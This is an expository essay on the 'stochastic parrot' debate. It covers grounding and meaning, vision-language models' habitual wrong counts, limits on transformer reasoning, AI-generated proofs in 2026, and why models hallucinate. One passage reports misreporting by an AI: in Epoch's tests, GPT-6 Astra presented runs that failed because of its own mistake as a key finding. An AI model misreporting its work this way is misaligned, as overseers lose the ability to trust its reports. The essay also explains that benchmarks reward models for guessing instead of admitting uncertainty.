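Bender and colleagues largely dropped these qualifications in 2021. They compressed the argument into a few sentences, referred readers to the 2020 paper, and concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models such as BERT do well on benchmarks. But researchers usually fine-tuned BERT on training examples from those benchmarks, a case the 2020 paper had expressly excluded. Bender and Koller wrote there that their argument did not apply to systems that also learn from reading-comprehension datasets, since those datasets specify how one piece of text relates to another. For such systems, the 2021 conclusion has to rest on the evidence about spurious cues.

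### The quarrel over "stochastic parrot"

Gyges uses this history to pose a dilemma. If the argument covers only models trained on string prediction alone, it concerns a type of model that has not been at the frontier for years, and Gyges compares it to a proof that telegraphs cannot carry video. If people apply it to chatbots that have also learned from images and rewards, as they routinely do, they are extending it to systems its premises don't cover.

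Bender, one of the original critics, granted in May 2026 that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition "in an extremely thin way". Bender also holds that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not a hypothesis that anyone could refute. Margaret Mitchell, another original critic, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, said in March 2026 that the phrase describes language models but not the AI systems that companies build on them.

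Both replies are fair to the 2021 text, but they are incomplete. The description could still be wrong, since its claims that a language model works "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning" can be checked against evidence. The model is also hard to separate from the system. Even with every tool switched off, a present-day chatbot runs on a network whose weights reflect images, human preferences and test results as well as text.

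Gyges overreaches in the other direction by claiming that the 2020 argument, taken literally, implies that models trained by reinforcement learning do have meaning. Bender and Koller said only that meaning could conceivably be learned, and only as far as the data represent somebody's intent. A reward for a correct multiple-choice answer represents very little of that intent. Gyges also objects that both papers treated text-only models as the whole frontier, although image-captioning systems had existed since 2015. This objection is reasonable for the later paper, but the earlier one discusses such work.

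Some of the disagreement arises because people use "stochastic parrot" to make different claims. Some mean a program that strings together word sequences it has counted, which describes the language models of the 1980s but not a transformer. Others mean that the model does not reason, or that nobody can hold it to what it says. Training on images makes little difference to any of these claims, and the last would stand however capable the models became. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests has changed the phrase to "stochastic flocks" when describing agentic systems.

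Gyges also worries that people who believe language models are useless will not prepare for harms that come from their being useful. Students can hand in model-written essays as homework only because the models write passable ones. The Chinese government is using models for minority languages to extend its surveillance, and whether anyone should fear the same elsewhere depends on whether it works. Gyges's worry is a good objection to the slogan as people use it, but a weaker one to Bender and colleagues, who warned about deliberate misuse because the text is so fluent.

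### A case for meaning without images

Bender's critics have also attacked the paper's definition of meaning. Gyges calls it circular because the paper defines meaning as involving something outside language, observes that the training data are language, and concludes that the data cannot teach meaning. On other theories, the way people use a word makes up at least part of its meaning, and a corpus records patterns of use. People learn some concepts, such as group theory and habeas corpus, mostly through language rather than direct experience. A defender could answer that people who learn such concepts from books already know a language in which other words connect to the world.

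Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, and argue that a text-only model can have one. They begin with an old puzzle about a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and only ever gets from one unknown character to another. A language model seems to be in the same position with vectors. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding. The first four tie a system's words to perception and action, to other words, to what two speakers share in conversation, or to a database of facts. Each of these connects one representation to another without explaining how any of them came to be about the world. The fifth, referential grounding, is the one that matters because it links a representation to the thing itself.

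On this view, adding images helps less than it seems to, because an image encoder only gives the model another kind of vector. The two philosophers imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have data from every sense, but like a language model, it would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world. They conclude that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They accept that such recordings would contain far more information about the world than text or captioned images.

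Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, so many philosophers hold that representation also requires a certain kind of history. On this view, a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because evolution selected it for responding to them, and it can therefore be wrong if it fires when there is no edge. Training is also a kind of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a developer rewards factually correct answers, training will favour internal states that track the facts, and tracking them will become the function of those states. They think pretraining alone may achieve this in limited domains.

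The argument is most convincing where the reward depends on the facts, as when software runs the code a model writes. Human raters who do not check a claim will reward it for sounding right, and training would then favor whatever matches the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also set communicative intent aside and do not claim that the models understand anything, so Bender and Koller could accept most of the argument's conclusion without giving up their own.

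Some evidence suggests that text alone teaches a model a good deal about how the world is arranged. In one of the studies that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numerical codes of some colours and asked for the codes of others, which it mostly got about right. It also handled directions such as left and north in small grid worlds made of text characters, even after the researchers rotated the worlds. Smaller models could not do this. The prompts gave GPT-3 a few links between words and the world, and it filled in the rest from relations it had learned from text. This suggests that a text corpus lacks such links more than it lacks information about how the world is arranged. If so, a fairly small amount of text paired with images might supply much of what is missing.

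Comparisons between networks suggest the same conclusion. According to Gyges, Minyoung Huh's team (2024) found that networks trained on text, images or sound arrange their internal representations in similar ways, and that the similarity increases as the networks get larger. Jiaang Li and colleagues had earlier found a correspondence between 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision networks. Gyges argues that this convergence refutes the parrot paper, because there would be no reason for a model that had learned only surface patterns to resemble one that had learned from photographs.

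This does count against the word "haphazardly", but it is doubtful that it counts against the 2020 argument. Bender and Koller had said that whatever the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents and the meaning relation. People who have seen the world write the text, so its statistics can mirror the world. Similar structure is also not enough to establish reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that indefinitely many networks of representations could each be internally coherent, so something outside a network has to make it the right one for our world. Similarly, a chart of the distances between eight unnamed towns may be accurate without identifying the towns. With enough towns at irregular distances, however, only one region of the map will fit. If the representations of text and images are similar enough, software might match them without captions, which would make it possible to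 pass the ridiculous test with the unlinked photographs.

Bender and Koller noticed a similar case in machine translation. Some systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it could instead show that accurate translation does not require meaning. With that explanation available, no success at a task can count against their argument.

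### Which questions an experiment can answer

A large part of the dispute is about how to define meaning, which no benchmark can settle. People who think meaning requires communicative intent will find at most a little of it in a model trained on captioned photographs, while people who require only that internal states track the world, because training selected them for it, may find meaning even in a model that has never processed a picture.

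Experiments can show what a system can do without grounding data, which forecasts made in 2020 underestimated. They can also show whether a model given such data uses it. "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" is now an ordinary question to ask a chatbot, but if the model could have guessed the answer without the picture, a correct answer is not evidence that it used the picture.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a test on this principle. They made images of familiar things with a well-known count changed, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. People checked the images and removed the doubtful ones, which left 1,392, counting each picture at three sizes. The researchers then put neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", to five commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1,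 o3 and o4-mini.

| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Correct answers, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or points | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
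| Optical illusions | Half the images altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9% (guessing gives about 50%) |
| Newly invented grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The average score over the seven groups was 17 per cent, and about three-quarters of all answers were the familiar number the researchers had expected. Every model scored 100 per cent on unaltered pictures. This shows that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, since a model that made no use of the legs in the picture would also output "four" for a puma.

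The models may fail to see the extra leg, or they may see it and answer from habit. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it was right on 95 per cent of the leg-counting pictures, so the output did contain information about the extra leg. This result covers only encoders that researchers can inspect, which excludes those of the five commercial models. When the team removed the background from the pictures, the models' accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent and the share of habitual answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent. Habit therefore explains a good part of the failure, but the models were also poor at counting, since they still got most of the pictures without backgrounds wrong.

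The habit need not come from text, since photographs of pumas show four legs as reliably as sentences about pumas mention them. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered image lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that language plays a part. But the models could not have learned the newly invented grids from text or photographs on the web, and more than half of their wrong answers on those grids followed the pattern of the neighbouring cells, which they picked up from the image itself.

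Reasoning and tools helped only to a limited extent. On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the models' written reasoning got longer, then fell as it grew longer still. In a matched comparison, letting o4-mini crop and zoom with code raised its score only from 23.2 to 25.1 per cent, mainly because it used the tools on just 30 per cent of the questions. Telling the models to double-check made little difference. Models that their developers had trained to count, one of them with only 2 billion parameters, averaged 36 per cent, so training can weaken the habit. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but all these models date from 2025 and the percentages may no longer be current. A wrong count also does not prove that a system lacks meaning, since people working under time pressure scored from about 45 to 96 per cent.

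### Where the reliance on text comes from

The most direct attempt to find a cause in the training is by Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model.) They studied LLaVA, a family of small open multimodal models. During instruction tuning on pictures, they tracked two quantities for each model answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ about an image $v$:

$$R=\log p_{\text{now}}(y\mid v,x)-\log p_{\text{before}}(y\mid v,x)$$

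$$B=\log p_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability the model now assigns to the answer, and $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. $R$ measures how much more likely the answer has become when the model can see the image, and $B$ how much more likely when it cannot. If training mainly taught the model to use the image, $R$ should grow faster than $B$. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the two rose almost together. In a later stage of preference training, the gain without the image was even larger than the gain with it.

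Chen and Li conclude that the training rewards the model for improving its text and lets it neglect the picture. The curves alone don't prove this, because a model in instruction tuning also learns the style and length of the expected answers, which makes those answers more likely with or without an image. Their second experiment, which added a penalty for increases in $B$ to the training objective and kept the model and data the same, is better evidence. In instruction tuning, the penalty improved most benchmark scores, usually by a point or two at most, and slightly lowered a few. The effect was larger in preference training, where the smaller LLaVA's rate of describing things that were not in the picture fell by 27 per cent on one benchmark. Part of that drop must come from the preference data, but the method also did better than other preference-training methods that used the same model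 and data.

The training objective was therefore one cause of the reliance on text, at least in these models, which were already old by 2026. This matters for the objection about meaning because the training data already contained the pairs of image and text that Bender and Koller asked for, but the objective rewarded improvements that the model could have made without using the images.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, instead studied what happens when a model answers. Their models had to use a picture to fill a gap in a caption. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and its picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model that sees only the words is likely to guess volleyball. The researchers collected cases where the text-only guess was wrong and divided them by whether the model corrected or kept its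 guess after seeing the image. Then they asked simpler questions about each picture.

Even when the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 kept the wrong word, it usually recognised what the image showed. In these cases, it correctly answered 93 per cent of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" and 88 per cent of those like "Are the women playing soccer?" But it correctly rejected the false alternative, "Are the women playing volleyball?", only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when it had corrected its guess. Three other small open models showed the same pattern.

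The right answer is always yes for the first two kinds of question and always no for the third, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100, 100 and 0. Some of the low scores on the third kind may therefore come from a tendency to agree. This tendency can't easily explain the whole difference between the two groups of cases, since both groups included the same kinds of question.

Fang and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred its wrong guess to the right word before it saw the picture. Across 2,839 captions and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the models completed captions correctly less often after seeing the picture when this preference was stronger. The researchers also counted how many of the picture's relevant details the caption already mentioned. Four of the five models answered correctly more often when the caption mentioned more of these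 details, so these models used the picture best when the words had already described much of it.

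## Which claimed limits on reasoning remained after reasoning training and code tools?

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma has given the likely answer instead of the correct one. Some critics argued that next-token predictors were bound to fail at reasoning too, and by 2023 they had better arguments than the earlier one about spurious cues in benchmarks. These new arguments concerned the length of a chain of reasoning, the depth of the network, and the training objective. All three were about a model that answers immediately, with no means of checking its work.

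OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Many systems also let the model run code.

### Errors that accumulate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularised the first argument in talks in 2023. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability $e$. The chance that every step is right is

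$$P=(1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand steps, its chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. For ten thousand steps, the chance is about one in 22,000. On this argument, a more accurate model would still collapse, but on longer tasks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a single error is final. An error need not be final, because a model can write later that step 40 was wrong and redo it. The assumption looked natural because a model cannot delete a token. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) listed the inability to modify text already produced among the weaknesses of next-word predictors.

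Suppose a check catches a share $d$ of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes each rejected step until it passes. The error rate per step falls to

$$e'=\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

If the check catches 99 per cent of errors, $e'$ is about one in 100,000, and the chance of getting through a thousand steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. The extra work is about one repeated step in a thousand. Checking only the final answer also works for a thousand steps, since ten independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. For ten thousand steps, it would take an average of about 22,000 attempts, so longer tasks need checks along the way.

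All this depends on how good the check is. A model that has misinterpreted the problem will probably repeat the mistake on every retry, and may approve it each time if it checks its own work. Software that runs the code or verifies the proof doesn't rely on the model's interpretation.

Models do correct themselves in practice. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives examples in which models trained on mathematics wrote Python code to check intermediate results, found an inconsistency, then went back and tried another approach. These selected examples show that recovery happens, but not how often. Recovery can also fail. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tests strong models on faulty partial reasoning from weaker ones, and distinguishes cases where the strong model recovers from cases where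 it keeps relying on the error.

A proof from November 2026 shows how long model-written proofs can now be. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, according to the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every inference. If the models had averaged one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of a flawless proof that long would have been about three in a hundred million.

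### What one pass can compute

The second argument is a theorem about the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer problem gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers for steps that depend on earlier results.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC⁰ in one pass, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the functions that constant-depth circuits can compute when their size is at most polynomial in the input's length and their gates include "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

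TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, but probably not the task of tracking where each of five cups in a row ends up after $n$ swaps, each of two cups. One can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. That is 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so the depth of this method grows with the number of swaps. A constant depth would be enough only if TC⁰ were equal to NC¹, a class that contains it, and most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

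The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A network with 60 layers may well have room for 20 rounds, so the theorem can't explain why a particular chatbot failed a short puzzle in 2023. It is more likely that the chatbot never learned the pairing method during training.

It also covers only a single pass, which produces a single token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. With the cups, the model can write out the order after each swap, so each pass only has to carry out one swap. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much these written steps add. They add little if their number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, but a number proportional to that length is enough for the cups, given a slight change to the standard transformer design. With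 polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Running code avoids the limit with less computation, because the model only has to write a short loop and the computer then performs the million swaps. Image input does not avoid it, because the picture and words still go through the same fixed stack of layers.

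These results describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. It is less clear whether trained models use their written steps in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reviews experiments that raise doubts. In one, which Merrill co-authored, models did about as well when strings of dots replaced the written reasoning. This is consistent with the theory, because a dot carries no result from one pass to the next. Dots give the network more room to work in parallel but no more depth, so a task that a model can solve with dots did not need a long sequence of steps. In another experiment, on leading open reasoning models, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, which leaves many steps that did have an effect.

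Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has a more skeptical explanation. He thinks the written steps work like words that people mumble to jog their memory. They make the model more likely to retrieve something resembling a solution from its training, but it mostly does not learn the underlying procedure. Kambhampati thinks Apple researchers exposed this in 2025, when they reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this quirk. His company sells those models, but he agreed that revisiting Apple's results would be interesting.

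### The pull of the probable answer

The third argument led McCoy and colleagues to predict that a system trained to predict text would do worse when the right answer is an improbable string, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Decoding a shift cipher is mechanical and works equally well whether the original text is meaningful or nonsense.

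"Embers of Autoregression" took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It then replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and finally shuffled the words. When the sentences were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences and 13 per cent of the improbable ones. It correctly reversed a list of words 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was not.

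Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher})\propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right should be zero for every wrong answer, which would make the second factor irrelevant, but a neural network's estimates are never that exact. In one test the correct sentence said that names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". If, for example, the model's reading of the cipher favours "chanted" by 0.9 to 0.1, but "changed" is a hundred times more common in such sentences, the products are 0.9 and 10, and the model chooses the wrong word. If the reading improves to 0.999 against 0.001, the products are 0.999 and 0.1, and it chooses the right one. Better decoding therefore reduces the bias towards probable answers but does not remove it.

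By the same reasoning, models should struggle with rare tasks, because less practice makes their estimates noisier. In a shift cipher, a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on the three most common shifts and under 3 per cent on all the others. With a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be".

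McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models and found the effect of probable answers in nearly every case. They claimed only that some problems are harder for these models, not impossible. They also conceded that left-to-right prediction may not be the specific cause, since any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the same sensitivity. None of these experiments changed the training objective while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence is a successful prediction, which is weaker than the evidence from the blank-filling experiments on the reversal curse.

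A reasoning model provides a partial test of whether these limits remain, because its developer added reasoning as a second training objective. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave a preview version of o1 several of the same tasks. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Its lowest accuracy nearly matched GPT-4's highest, but the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers had not narrowed.

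Performance on rare tasks improved much more. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy, so they had o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i", and it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. o1 scored 100 per cent when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters, but the second task took far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought, the length of which OpenAI reports to the user.

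McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the limits that remained. o1 still generates its reasoning steps from probabilities, and it may also favour a line of reasoning because the final answer looks plausible. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so the comparison with GPT-4 isn't matched and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Tests from 2025 found similar behaviour, though mostly in models that are less relevant now. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models generally decrypted familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than the unstructured private data that people actually encrypt. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, correctly decoded "good deeds bring joy". When the correct answer was the nonsense word "rakibo", it followed the correct procedure but wrote "ranker".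 These tests don't show whether the models of late 2026 still make such mistakes without tools.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that tools should remove the problem. A three-line Python program works equally well on real words and other strings, but it helps only if the model writes it. In the altered-picture tests of Vo and colleagues, o4-mini often did not use its tools.

### Proofs and office work in late 2026

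On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and neighbouring fields. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems of theoretical computer science. It implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard method's approximation is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast algorithm can do it. This proof and some of the others come with Lean certificates. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

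So the claim that these systems cannot reason reliably over long stretches is false where software can check the result. Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval also seems to fit these results poorly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another of the 372 results settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most specialists expected. A bias towards the expected answer did not prevent that result, though a model may still have a strong bias towards probable text and overcome it when a proof has to pass a check.

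It is harder to tell how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the surrounding system. Some mathematical systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, rely on Lean to verify their work. Bubeck said that OpenAI's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem came from the model's own chain of thought without such help, but OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that chain. If Bubeck is right, the model does not always need an outside checker when it answers, though its training may have depended on one.

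Although the Unique Games paper was excellent in the respects a proof checker can verify, Moshkovitz criticized flaws that only a human reader can judge. Moshkovitz called it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. Many citations were irrelevant, and the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar split when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as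 coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included too much information.

One failure fits the compounding-error argument well. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. No program flagged the mistake, and GPT-6 Astra then presented the failed runs as a key finding about what those models could do.

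Newer models still did not meet the employee standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The limit on depth applied to a single pass of the network, so a model that writes out its steps or runs code is no longer subject to it. Errors compounded when work went unchecked, whether in one pass or many. Models favor probable answers because they learn from text, and o1 shows that reasoning training can reduce the effect of this tendency without removing it.

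The weakness in open-ended work may come from the training signal. Quanta Magazine notes that code and proofs provide convenient training signals. But no program can check whether a chart is cluttered or a finding is important, and human judgements are slower and less consistent. This explanation fits both the badly written proof and Epoch's results, but nobody has tested it by training one model with and without good feedback on such tasks. The models may also have lacked background that Epoch's staff take for granted, and 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample. Epoch had already dropped a twelfth kind of task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

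## Why do models with search still state falsehoods?

Many of the questions people ask chatbots are about facts, such as when someone was born or what a court decided. By 2026, all the major providers offered search to help answer them. Search addresses one cause of false answers that Weidinger and colleagues identified in 2021, which is that a model's knowledge is limited to its training text. Models with search still state falsehoods, partly because they don't always find or use the right page and partly because their training encourages them to guess when they don't know.

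### A theorem about false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

One explanation starts from the idea that producing true statements is in some sense harder than recognising them. All the plausible statements of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a particular person a birthday, can be divided into a set of true ones, $V$ (for valid), and a set of false ones, $E$ (for errors). In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a coin toss decides whether the next statement is a true one from the training data or a false one picked at random from $E$, and the task is to tell which. Any language model can attempt this without further training. It counts as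 accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and as rejecting it otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if the training data contain no false statements at all, every base model satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
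| $\text{err}$ | Probability that a statement the model generates is false | at least 0.19 |
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | Share of wrong verdicts on the Is-It-Valid problem | 0.10 |
| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | Number of true statements divided by number of false ones | about 1/364 |
| $\delta$ | Miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts differs from their share of the training data | 0.01 |

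Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, leaving aside leap years and the answer "I don't know". If the model gets 10 per cent of the verdicts wrong and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least $0.20-0.003-0.01$, or about 19 per cent, of the birthdays it generates are false.

To prove the bound, suppose the model accepts a fraction $f$ of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates them at least a fraction $f$ of the time. Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up a fraction $g$ of the training data. A well-calibrated model gives rejected statements a total probability of at least $g-\delta$. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the true ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and the rest goes to rejected false statements. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected false statements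 gives $\text{err}\ge f+g-|V|/|E|-\delta$. Since half the statements in the test are true and half are false, $f+g$ is twice $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training loss. Training that has reached a minimum has already made such simple corrections. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if their average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains, even if individual forecasts are wrong.

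### Facts seen only once

A model can learn to recognise misspelled words because spelling has patterns. But a model that has never read when someone was born can't distinguish the right date from the others, because birthdays don't follow a pattern it could learn.

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a simpler rule, which extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. A base model's rate of false statements should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

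The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicate how many people's birthdays are missing from it. A calibrated model still produces dates for those people about as often as the training text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. The errors therefore come from missing birthdays, not from the model forgetting birthdays it has read once.

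The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. One of them is $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. The rule is therefore weak for small datasets. For large ones it is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated training method whose error rate is only slightly higher than the share of one-off facts.

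### What the theorem applies to

The proof doesn't rely on next-token prediction or the transformer. Kalai and colleagues think that, statistically, a model predicting one word at a time matters no more than a person speaking one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of its data, which can include images. Using a diffusion model, which fills in blanks instead of predicting from left to right, may reduce the reversal curse, but the bound on false statements still holds.

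Weidinger and colleagues were therefore right that cleaning the training text would not be enough. The theorem assumes perfectly clean text, and real text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories that should lead to more errors.

A model's design can add further errors. A word-counting model from the 1980s that looked only at the last two words could not use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half its prompts began with "She" and half with "He", it would be wrong at least half the time. In a modern example, DeepSeek-V3 receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and in ten trials it counted two or three Ds. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably finds one. Reasoning can fix this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's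 birthday.

Models also make false statements about facts they can otherwise state correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, switched off search and all other tools and asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description. Only one fact in each description distinguished the two. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

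Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very common in the training text. A model choosing between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may wrongly pick Einstein as the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Similarly, models tested by Vo and colleagues said a five-legged puma had four legs. Hu and colleagues also asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for a Gemini model to 36.4 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Search would probably not help much here, because the models already had the information they needed.

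### A model can decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although some writers have concluded that it is inevitable in general. Anyone could build a system that never states a falsehood by having it look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise answer "I don't know". This system would be badly calibrated, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. That makes $\delta$ large, so the theorem no longer implies that the system must make errors.

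Post-training can make a model less well calibrated, since it rewards the model for something other than matching the training text. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But poor calibration doesn't make a model truthful, because a model can depart from its training text either by guessing more often or by declining to answer more often.

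Search helps by making the right answer easier to recognise. A second version of the theorem covers answers to a prompt. If the prompt includes a page with the right birthday, a competent model should make few mistakes on the Is-It-Valid problem, so the lower bound on its errors falls too. If the search finds nothing useful, the right answer is no easier to recognise, and whether the model guesses depends on how its developer trained it.

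### Tests that reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess after post-training because most benchmarks reward guessing. The usual benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing an unknown birthday at random gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than none. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

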